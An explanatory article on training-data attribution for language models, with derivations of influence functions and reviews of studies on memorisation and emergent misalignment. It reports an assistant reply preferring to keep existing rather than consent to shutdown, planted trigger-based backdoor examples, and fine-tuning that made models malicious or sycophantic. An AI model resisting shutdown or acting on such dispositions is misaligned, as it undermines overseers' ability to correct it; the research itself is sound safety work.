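# Training-Data Attribution as Evidence of Where a Language Model's Tested Behaviour Comes From

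## What training-data attribution can say about a tested behaviour

Training-data attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much particular training documents contributed to a machine-learning model's output. When a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gives the right answer on a test, it is often unclear whether the model learned how to find the answer or is only repeating it from its training data. Researchers can investigate this with attribution by looking for the parts of the training text that made the answer more likely.

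Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that any particular output fits many pathways, from simple memorisation to creative problem solving. A school problem that Grosse (2023) used as an example in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, illustrates this. Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many did she sell altogether? A model that correctly answers 72 may have been trained on this very problem and its solution, perhaps with another girl's name. Or it may have learned to halve a number and add from thousands of unrelated sums, recipes and invoices. Asking the model for its working does not show which happened, since the working could be a copy too.

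The difference matters when the question changes. A model that stored the solution may still answer 72 when Natalia sells a third as many clips in May. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes a similar result. When researchers made a well-known brainteaser much simpler, models often still replied with the pattern of the famous answer.

Chess allows a more controlled test. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares models' play on three sets of 500 positions. Every position in the familiar set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side and appeared nowhere in that database. For the strangest set, a program scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces a side over random squares.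 The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the scattered boards, models running with little or no step-by-step reasoning fell to the level of random play, and all the models proposed illegal moves far more often. The illegal moves are more telling than the weaker play, because a scattered board might be harder to play well but a knight moves the same way on every board. Newer models did better overall but improved least on the strangest positions.

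Pleiss and colleagues had to guess what was in the models' training data based on how famous a position is. Attribution starts from the training documents, so it requires access to them, and usually to the model's internals too.

### How training text ends up in a model

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training sets the values of the formula's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them.

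During training, a program feeds the model a passage and compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow. The loss penalizes poor predictions and equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This logarithm, called the log-probability, is zero when the probability is 1 and grows more negative as the token becomes less likely. Log-probabilities are convenient because they add up along an answer, whereas probabilities multiply. If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.2, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30, so the loss on that answer is 2.30.

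The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program then moves on to the next batch of text. Pretraining repeats this over a very large general collection. For example, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) pretrained a model of 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages containing 160 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set, such as example conversations or replies that human raters preferred. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

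A trained model's parameters don't record which documents changed them. If Natalia's problem was in the training data, it changed a huge number of parameters slightly, and those changes are mixed with the changes from all the other data. Researchers therefore have to estimate where an answer came from.

### Memorisation, generalisation and learned dispositions

Memorisation here means producing an answer because the same or nearly the same text was in the training data. Many researchers use a stricter definition, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) gives exact reproduction of training sequences as a prominent one. One reason to use the looser sense is that a model can rely on stored text without repeating any one passage word for word. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models pieced memories together from partly overlapping passages.

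A model generalises when it uses patterns from its training text to produce an answer that the text did not contain. Pleiss and colleagues instead define the terms by performance, with memorisation as accuracy on inputs like the training data and generalisation as accuracy on inputs unlike it. Their definition suits an experiment, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model that worked out the best move in a famous chess opening, rather than recalling it, would still count as memorising because famous openings appear in the training data.

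A learned disposition is a tendency that also appears on inputs unlike the training examples. The term is useful for behaviour that is neither right nor wrong. Grosse and colleagues examined a conversation in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing. The model could have pieced this reply together from lines in robot fiction, or the reply could reflect a tendency that would reappear if a user proposed, in different words, to replace the assistant with a newer one. The difference would matter a good deal to a safety tester, but the reply alone provides little evidence for either explanation.

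Language models, and even single answers, can combine memorisation and generalisation. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that language models can reproduce passages of their training text verbatim and also solve tasks for which they had few or no examples. A model might answer Natalia's question by combining a stored fact (half of 48 is 24) with a general method for "how many altogether" problems.

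Memorising can even help a model generalise. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a learner that stores the penguin as an exception, so it does not have to change its general idea of a bird to fit it. Attribution should therefore usually estimate how much of a test result depends on stored text.

### The counterfactual, and where the method came from

Training-data attribution is about how a model's answer would change if its developers had left a given document out of the training data, or had added it. The direct way to measure this is to train the model with and without the document and compare the answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats the effect of removing a document as the gold-standard definition of its influence, but describes computing that effect exactly as infeasible.

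*LoRIF* (2026) measured the effect of removing each of 50 short training examples, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024 text sequences. Because randomness in training can drown out the effect of one example, the experiment repeated the comparison from 50 random starting points. Each repeat required one model trained on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs. This is impractical for a model that is expensive to train even once.

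Long before language models, statisticians got around this problem with influence functions. An influence function estimates, from the fitted model alone, how a result would shift if a data point had slightly more or less weight. The usual reference is Frank Hampel's 1974 paper in robust statistics, a field that grew partly out of the worry that a few data points might have an outsized effect on an analysis. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the technique into deep learning in 2017. For some years it was limited to fairly small networks, because the calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models previously studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters. Their 2023 study, carried out at the AI company Anthropic with university researchers, extended the method to language models with up to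 52 billion parameters.

Influence functions estimate the effect of slightly changing a training example's weight, which can differ from the effect of removing the example. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions for neural networks have matched the effect of removal poorly, and they interpret their scores as describing the model close to its final trained state. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of real changes in the data.

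Influence rankings can differ even without approximation error. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by their influence on an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation. The rankings differed depending on whether they measured the effect of removing an example or of giving it extra weight. So "influence" has a definite meaning only once the researcher has specified what changes in the training, how the model responds to the change, and which number records the effect.

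### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that an answer "comes from" a document can be making claims of very different strength. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates these claims using a simple example, in which a user asks for the diameter of the moon and a model replies "3,475 kilometers".

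The weakest claim is that a document resembles the model's answer. For example, an astronomy page that gives the same figure as the answer supports it, and an ordinary word search would find that page. This resemblance depends only on the two texts, so the page would support the answer just as well if a different model had given it, or if the page had gone online after training ended.

A further claim is that a document raised the answer's probability. Influence scores estimate this effect for one particular trained model. The astronomy page is an obvious candidate, but text that never mentions the moon's size may have contributed too. Chang and colleagues compared ways of finding the passages behind factual answers. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, was better at finding passages that state the fact. Their own gradient-based method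 was better at finding passages that made the answer more probable when the model took one extra training step on them. Some of those passages did not contain the fact and only strengthened the model's tendency to give common names or the kind of answer that fits the question.

An attribution method can rank documents that merely resemble the test question above those the model learned the answer from. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. With a single document per fact, an established method called TRAK ranked the right document first about nine times in ten. When they added documents in the same format as the test question but about irrelevant functions, TRAK's success rate dropped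 to nearly zero.

The strongest claim is that the behaviour would vanish without the document. For the moon question, Worledge and colleagues propose comparing the original reply with that of a model trained without the document. The document affected the content if the new model's reply is "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it is "3,475,000 meters", which is substantively the same as the original.

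Many documents that raise a probability would fail this test. If removing one lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.8, the model will most likely still give that answer. Common facts also have many sources. Yu and colleagues give the example of Marie Curie's birthplace, which may appear in dozens of differently worded articles, so deleting one leaves the others in place. Removing relevant documents in bulk has a clearer effect. In *Rewriting History* (2025), every such intervention lowered average accuracy on the questions concerned, although a lower average does not mean the model lost the ability to answer them.

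Showing that a model memorised an output requires more than one of these claims. Worledge and colleagues suggest a possible criterion, that a training document should both match the output exactly and be highly influential. Grosse suggests that if a model solves a programming problem and a search of the entire training set finds nothing similar, the model is probably doing something more creative. That inference depends on how thorough the search is, and his team could search only a fraction of the pretraining text.

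### The steps of an attribution study

In practice the work runs in roughly this order.

1. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a model, and the stage of training to examine, since an assistant's reply may owe more to fine-tuning than to pretraining or the other way round.
2. The researcher fixes the query, meaning the prompt and the completion whose source is in question, and the measurement, the number that stands for the behaviour. The log-probability of the completion is a common choice.
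3. An influence function or a similar formula then yields a score for each document considered, as an estimate of how much that document moved the measurement.
4. The researcher runs this calculation over the training data, or over as large a part of it as the budget allows, and ranks the documents.
5. Someone reads the documents at the top. For Natalia's problem they might be copies of the same question, other sums with the same structure, or pages that merely mention clips.
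6. Where the cost permits, the researcher removes high-scoring documents, trains again and measures whether the behaviour changes.
7. The researcher compares the outcome with other tests for memorisation and decides which of the three claims the evidence supports, and for how much of the behaviour.

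## Choosing the behaviour, the model and the training stage to attribute

Influence functions cannot trace a pass or fail mark directly, because tiny changes in the model's parameters hardly ever alter it. Suppose a model passes an item when it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If a small change in the parameters moves those probabilities from 0.400 and 0.300 to 0.401 and 0.299, the mark is still a pass. The mark's gradient is zero, so every training document would get a score of zero. The mark changes only where the two probabilities cross, and it has no gradient there because it jumps. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran into this problem when tracing how models learn grammar, and they replaced accuracy with a smooth measurement.

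The formula that Grosse and colleagues use works with many smooth measurements, such as a logit (the raw number that a model computes for a token before converting it into a probability) or the loss on a query. The choice matters because a document can raise one measurement without changing another.

### Log-probability and contrast

For the invented test item "Which planet has the shortest day?", the right answer is Jupiter and a tempting wrong one is Saturn. If each name is a single token and the model gives Jupiter a probability of 0.40 and Saturn 0.30, the simplest measurement, the log-probability of the right answer, is ln 0.40 = −0.92.

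Suppose one training document is a quiz sheet with many questions about planets but nothing on the length of their days, and another is an encyclopedia article explaining that Jupiter turns faster than any other planet. The table shows what might happen if each had more weight in training. The effects are exaggerated to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| | Probability of Jupiter | Probability of Saturn | Log-probability of Jupiter | Margin |
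|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.92 | 0.29 |
| More weight on the quiz sheet | 0.48 | 0.36 | −0.73 | 0.29 |
| More weight on the encyclopedia article | 0.44 | 0.26 | −0.82 | 0.53 |

The quiz sheet makes the model more likely to answer such a question with the name of any planet, which raises the log-probability of Jupiter by 0.18. The article raises it by only 0.10. A researcher who ranked documents by their effect on this log-probability would therefore put the quiz sheet first, although it does not make Jupiter more likely relative to Saturn.

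The last column shows the margin, s(x+) − s(x−), where s is the log-probability, x+ the right answer and x− the wrong one. Anything that raises the probabilities of both answers by the same factor cancels out. The quiz sheet does not change the margin and the article raises it by 0.24, so the ranking of the two documents reverses.

Dai and colleagues convert the margin into the logistic margin loss, −log σ(margin), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) turns any margin into a number between 0 and 1. Here σ(margin) is Jupiter's share of the two answers' combined probability, 0.40/0.70 = 0.57, which gives a loss of 0.56. For a single item, this conversion does not change the ranking of documents, because it multiplies all their scores by the same factor. When a researcher pools many items, however, each item's margin counts in proportion to σ(−m), which is 0.43 for the planet question but only 0.01 for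 an item on which the right answer has a probability of 0.90 and the wrong one 0.01. The loss therefore gives most weight to weak preferences and mistakes. This suits a study of how a model acquires a skill it performs unreliably, but it suits a researcher poorly if they suspect that the model's most confident passes are memorised.

A contrast also requires a suitable wrong answer. Multiple-choice tests supply one, but a free-form reply has no obvious wrong version. The choice of wrong answer also determines what cancels out. If "Tuesday" were the wrong answer paired with Jupiter, for example, the quiz sheet would get a high score again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that, for facts and two points of grammar, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave much the same result as using a contrast. For two other points of grammar, the contrast was essential.

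Long answers are also difficult because the tokens that decide the mark may be a small part of the text. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on science questions with explanations. They gave some training examples a wrong answer and others an explanation that did not match the question, then tried to find the corrupted examples with different measurements. Measuring only the answer token, by its logit or its margin over the highest-scoring alternative, gave detection scores of 0.64 to 0.94 for the wrong answers, where 1 is perfect. Measuring the loss on the explanation gave only 0.11 to 0.13. For the mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better than the answer margin, scoring 0.60 against 0.24 in a simple comparison of gradients. Averaging the loss over the whole response worked better for bad explanations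 than for bad answers, probably because the many other tokens diluted the signal from the answer.

The answer's logit can work better than the margin, even when the answer is what matters. In another experiment, Li and colleagues planted examples that taught the model to answer wrongly when a trigger appeared in a particular context. TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons from several points in training, detected these examples with a score of 0.87 using the answer's logit, 0.78 using the margin and 0.48 using the loss on the whole response. Removing the 10% of the data ranked highest by the logit and retraining the model cut the trigger's success rate from 81% to about 5%. No measurement was best for every method and task, so an attribution study is more convincing if it tries more than one.

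### A direction that stands for a trait

Some behaviours have no single right or wrong answer. A model can flatter a user in many ways, and the log-probability of one flattering reply also reflects its topic, vocabulary and length. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that scores based on the loss for a single query therefore favour documents that superficially resemble that query.

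For example, Kowal and colleagues wanted to trace the malice in a model's reply to a question about revenge. The reply recommends buying a weapon on the black market and mentions identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws in passing. The researchers grouped the training examples by subject, using a separate model's internal features to identify the subjects. With ordinary influence functions, the top groups instead concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

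One method measures the trait inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that seem to correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates activations with the trait from activations without it. If v is the direction and a the activations, v · a is a single number that indicates how strongly the trait is present. This number changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so it can serve as the measurement.

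Kowal and colleagues replace the gradient of the query's loss in the influence function with the gradient of v · a and keep the rest of the formula. Their queries are the model's own replies that a judge model rated highest for the trait. On the revenge example, the top groups now concerned slavery and historical oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime, and came almost entirely from the harmful half of the training data. The top group scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions, but this ratio means little by itself because one score estimates a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

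The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow area makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on four datasets, each half sound and half corrupted. The corrupted halves contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty school maths. One faulty solution to Natalia's clip problem, for example, doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets 144. The researchers then ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or the lowest scores, retrained the models and had the judge rate them for malice and sycophancy.

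Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them. For insecure code, the full dataset gave a malice score of about 1 out of 100, and the selected examples gave scores roughly ten times as high. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim than its results section, describing only "comparable performance" to influence functions.

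Two simpler baselines also use the direction v but do not use gradients. Vector Filter scores an example by how far its activations point along v. Projection Difference subtracts the same score for the reply the model would have given anyway, so an example scores highly only if it would push the model further towards the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 1,170 with Concept Influence, 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter. The first two times exclude the compute-intensive preparation of the Hessian. Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the harmful examples looked least like the behaviour under test.

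On a real collection of assistant conversations, though, Vector Filter did best. Fine-tuning on the whole collection raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest also reached 67, with a malice score of 0.8. This complicates the use of such results as evidence about attribution. Vector Filter doesn't estimate what training on an example would do, so a ranking can be useful for filtering without measuring influence.

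### Pretraining or fine-tuning

An attribution study usually covers either pretraining or fine-tuning, not both. Grosse and colleagues took many of their queries, including the refusal to be shut down, from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant, but computed the influence scores on four pretrained models, all smaller than the one behind the assistant. They point out that their results concern how a reply became part of the model's "initial repertoire" before fine-tuning, not why the assistant gave that reply rather than another.

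Suppose pretraining raises the probability of a plea against shutdown from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and fine-tuning raises it to one in two. The increase in natural log-probability is more than twice as large in pretraining as in fine-tuning (13.8 against 6.2), yet users would almost never have seen the plea without fine-tuning. Novels about robots might account for the first increase, and a few hundred example conversations for the second. A safety tester trying to explain the product's behaviour needs evidence about both stages, but Grosse and colleagues leave combining them to later work.

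Model size is a separate problem. Influential documents differed so much between the smaller and larger models that Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized assistant.

Fine-tuning is easier to study because the datasets are often small enough for researchers to score every example and retrain many times. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* to test whether all harmful examples contribute equally to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model already trained to follow instructions, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and repeated the work with bad advice about cars and about education.

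Each model answered 44 test questions, ten times each. Some asked for help in an emergency, and others asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model rated every reply from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and replies rated below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of OLMo's replies were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after training on the career advice.

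Paulo and colleagues used the same ratings for the measurement. They weighted each reply's gradient by its rating minus the average rating of the ten replies to that question. If there were only two replies, rated 2 and 8, their weights would be −3 and +3. Features that both replies share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancel, and the difference in alignment remains. This is a contrast like the one between Jupiter and Saturn, but the alternatives are the model's own replies, so it works for questions without a fixed answer.

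The researchers then removed a fifth of the career data and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition. Removing a random fifth barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it from 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Choosing examples with WildGuard, a ready-made classifier for harmful text, had less effect. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

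Training on small selections produced larger gaps. Models trained on the most influential tenth were misaligned about 20 percentage points more often than models trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth were misaligned about 20 points less often. Misalignment also tended to rise with influence across the tenths in between, so the scores are informative about ordinary examples as well as extreme ones. However, training on the least influential examples still produced misaligned models.

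The scores also carried over between kinds of question. For example, rankings based only on questions about the model's views and personality still predicted which data would lead to dangerous answers in emergencies. This fits a learned disposition better than it fits repeating stored advice, since career tips don't say what to do when a child has swallowed a battery.

The examples that scored as most influential differed between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, all of which became misaligned when trained on the same data. For the car advice, the rank correlations between most models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the difference. Filtering OLMo's data with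 another model's scores generally had a weaker effect than filtering it with OLMo's own. Scores were not clearly more similar between models from the same family. These results are a reason not to use a small model as a stand-in for the one under test, at least for fine-tuned behaviour.

Paulo and colleagues also could not find out what made the influential examples influential. Some of the top ones are absurd, such as advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the lowest suggests that a software engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course, which is unhelpful but not malicious. The researchers had a judge model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and confidence. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed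 misalignment less than selecting it by influence. The examples' length and training loss predicted little. Models trained on the least influential fifth also gave bad advice less often within the narrow subject itself, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. Part of the explanation may therefore be that some influential examples spread misalignment simply by more strongly teaching the model to give bad advice in that subject.

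## How an influence score is calculated

Calculating an influence score requires the finished model, the query and its measurement, the training document, and an estimate of the loss function's curvature around the trained parameters.

The classical derivation of the influence function, which Grosse and colleagues follow, treats training as a search for the parameters θ that make C(θ), the average loss over N documents, as small as possible. To give document z extra weight, add a term to what training minimises:

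C(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Here L(z, θ) is the loss on z and ε (epsilon) is the extra weight. For a document that appears once in the training data, setting ε = 1/N is like adding a second copy, and setting ε = −1/N is like removing it.

At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so for any ε the best parameters satisfy

∇C(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. If ε rises a little, the second term grows and θ has to move until the two terms balance again. How far it moves depends on how quickly ∇C changes along the way. The Hessian, H, records this. It is the matrix of second derivatives of C, with a row and a column for every parameter. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

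H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

This is the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight. To get from there to the measurement f, the chain rule multiplies each parameter's shift by the rate at which f changes with that parameter, and adds up the results:

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The right-hand side is the influence score. ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which the document's loss rises, and the minus sign reverses it to give the direction in which training on the document would move the parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts this movement to account for the rest of the training data, so parameters move little where the loss curves steeply and far where it is nearly flat. ∇f(θ) gives how much the measurement changes with each parameter. A document scores highly if training on it would move parameters that can change easily and that matter for the query.

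### An example with one parameter

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model is a single number θ, and the loss on each number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 3. The gradient of the average loss is θ − 3, which rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1, so H = 1.

The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and dθ/dε is 3. Adding a second copy gives the 6 an extra weight of 1/4, so the formula predicts a shift of +0.75. The exact shift is +0.6, because the mean of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 6 is 3.6. The formula overestimates the shift because it assumes that θ keeps moving at its initial rate, whereas the gradient for the 6 shrinks as θ gets closer to it. The formula underestimates the shift from removing the only 6. It predicts −0.75, but the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, a shift of −1.

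Suppose the query is the number 5 and the measurement is its loss, ½(θ − 5)². At θ = 3 the gradient of this loss is −2, so the score of the 6 is −(−2) × 1 × (−3) = −6. Multiplying by 1/4 gives a predicted change of −1.5. The actual change is −1.02, as the query loss falls from 2 to 0.98.

The prediction is almost 50% larger than the true change, but the ranking is correct, and most attribution studies need only the ranking. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have scores of +4, +2 and 0, and the exact effects of adding a copy of each are in the same order.

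Papers differ in their sign convention. In the example, a helpful document has a negative score because the measurement is a loss, and a lower loss is better. Grosse and colleagues measure the log-probability of the completion instead, so their helpful documents have positive scores. Sindlinger and colleagues measure the loss but leave out the minus sign, because they estimate the effect of removing a document rather than adding weight to it. Under their convention, the 6 in the example would give a score of +6. Anyone comparing lists of "most influential" documents from two papers should first check what each paper measures and whether it estimates the effect of adding weight to a document or removing it.

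### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that a single θ minimises the loss, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. These assumptions all hold in the example, but almost none of them hold for a language model.

Large networks have many equally good solutions. Even a tiny model can have this property. For example, a model whose output is a + b fits the number 3 just as well with a = 1 and b = 2 as with a = 0 and b = 3. The loss is flat along the line joining these solutions, so H has no inverse and using the formula amounts to dividing by zero.

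Developers also stop training early, to save money or to avoid overfitting. The gradient ∇C is then not zero, so the derivation's first equation is false. The loss can also curve downwards in some directions at that point. If H were −1 in the example, the formula would predict that a second 6 moves θ away from 6.

Researchers usually make two repairs. The first, damping, adds a positive number λ to every entry on the diagonal of the matrix before it is inverted. With λ = 1 in the example, the formula divides by 2 instead of 1, and the predicted shift falls from 0.75 to 0.375. The same λ barely changes the estimated movement in a direction where the curvature is 100, but cuts it about a hundredfold where the curvature is 0.01. The training data constrain the parameters least in these nearly flat directions.

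The other repair replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which is the average of Jᵀ H_out J over the training data. J lists how each of the model's outputs changes with each parameter, and H_out is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs alone. In effect G treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters. For the usual language-model loss it never has negative curvature, so G + λI, where I is the identity matrix, always has an inverse. The formula that Grosse and colleagues apply to language models is therefore

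−∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

### Do the scores match retraining?

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the results of deleting training examples one at a time and retraining. They reported rank correlations, where 1 means the two methods rank the examples in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

Their smallest network classified flowers from a few measurements, and they could compute its Hessian exactly. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that helps the loss curve upwards, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Approximating the Hessian made only a marginal difference here, so the errors came mostly from the formula's assumptions.

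Image classifiers gave similar results. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Correlations for the small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Scores were more accurate for the most influential training examples than for ordinary ones, which helps somewhat when researchers read only the highest-scoring examples.

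On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations for both test images were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues also doubted the retraining results, because training the original model for two more passes over all the data lowered the loss on one test image by 0.68. A change that large could hide the effect of deleting a single photograph.

### The five sources of error, and a different target

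Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the mismatch into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution, while the formula describes movement away from the existing one.
2. The proximity gap. Damping acts like a penalty on leaving the trained parameters. With a damping of 1 in the example, even an exact solution moves θ by only 0.33, not 0.6.
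3. The non-convergence gap. If training in the example had stopped at θ = 2.5, retraining to the end with a second 6 would shift θ by 1.1, but 0.5 of that would come from finishing the training.
4. Linearisation error. The formula extends the initial rate of change in a straight line, which is why it predicted 0.75 instead of 0.6.
5. Solver error. For a large model, researchers can only approximate the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient.

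To measure each part, they deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and compared the outputs of the resulting networks. The first three parts dominated on every task, from regression to a small language model. The last two parts were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In the language model, unfinished training contributed most.

Bae and colleagues call the first three "gaps" because they see them as differences between questions, not mistakes in the calculation. The third gap even counts in favour of influence functions, since someone asking about the second 6 does not want to know what longer training would have done. They therefore defined a new target that leaves the gaps out, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the θ that minimises

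(1/N) Σ D(new outputs, old outputs) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

where θₛ is the trained model, finished or not. The middle term is the extra weight on the document, and the last penalises any movement of the parameters. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the altered model's outputs on each training document have drifted from the old ones. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the outputs y, then D = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ), the amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs yₛ.

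The effect is like training the model on its own predictions. If the model currently gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.40 somewhere in a training document, the objective holds it to 0.40 there rather than pushing it towards the word that actually follows. The trained model is therefore already the optimum when ε = 0, however early its developers stopped training. Differentiating as before gives −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ). *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the damped Gauss-Newton formula is the exact influence for this objective rather than an approximation to the classical one. In the example, the proximal response to a second 6 is +0.33 and the damped formula predicts +0.375, so only linearisation error remains.

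Bae and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the influence scores and the change in test loss after each kind of response, for five networks trained on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
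| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations with retraining are lower than many of those Basu and colleagues found, probably in part because Basu and colleagues tested mostly high-scoring examples, while Bae and colleagues chose examples at random. The correlations in the last column are much higher, but LeNet's 0.52 shows that the ranking can be unreliable even with this easier target.

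Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal response is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. But whether a model would have passed a test without a certain document is a question about retraining, and the first two columns give little reason to trust influence scores for answering it.

Grosse and colleagues expect the proximal response to miss the formation of complex circuits (groups of parameters that together carry out a computation) and large-scale reorganisations of what a model has learned, because it covers only small changes to the finished model. If a few thousand worked sums early in training led a model to develop a method for addition, later sums might only refine it. The score for an early sum reflects how an extra copy of it would adjust the finished method, not whether the method would have developed without that sum.

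Because of this locality, a passage that the model has memorised perfectly may get a low score when damping is used, even if the model could never have produced the passage without training on it. A model has almost nothing left to learn from a token to which it already gives a probability of 0.999, because the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has a size of only 0.001, compared with 0.6 for a token with a probability of 0.40.

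### Approximating the curvature

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. But calculating the score requires only the product of the inverse matrix and one gradient. Researchers usually compute (G + λI)⁻¹∇f once for each query and then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient.

The crudest shortcut is the gradient dot product, which replaces the matrix with the identity and so ignores curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the query is equally sensitive to both, so ∇f = (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (−3, 0) and document B has (0, −1). The dot product gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, but dividing by the curvatures changes these to 0.3 and 10. A has the larger gradient, but it acts on a parameter that the rest of the data constrain tightly. In a language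 model, changes along such high-curvature directions often affect many texts at once, and *Steering by Influence* describes the curvature correction as favouring influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the whole model.

LiSSA, an older method that Koh and Liang adopted, approaches the right product by repetition. To multiply a vector v by (G + λI)⁻¹, it starts from r₀ = v and repeats

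rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

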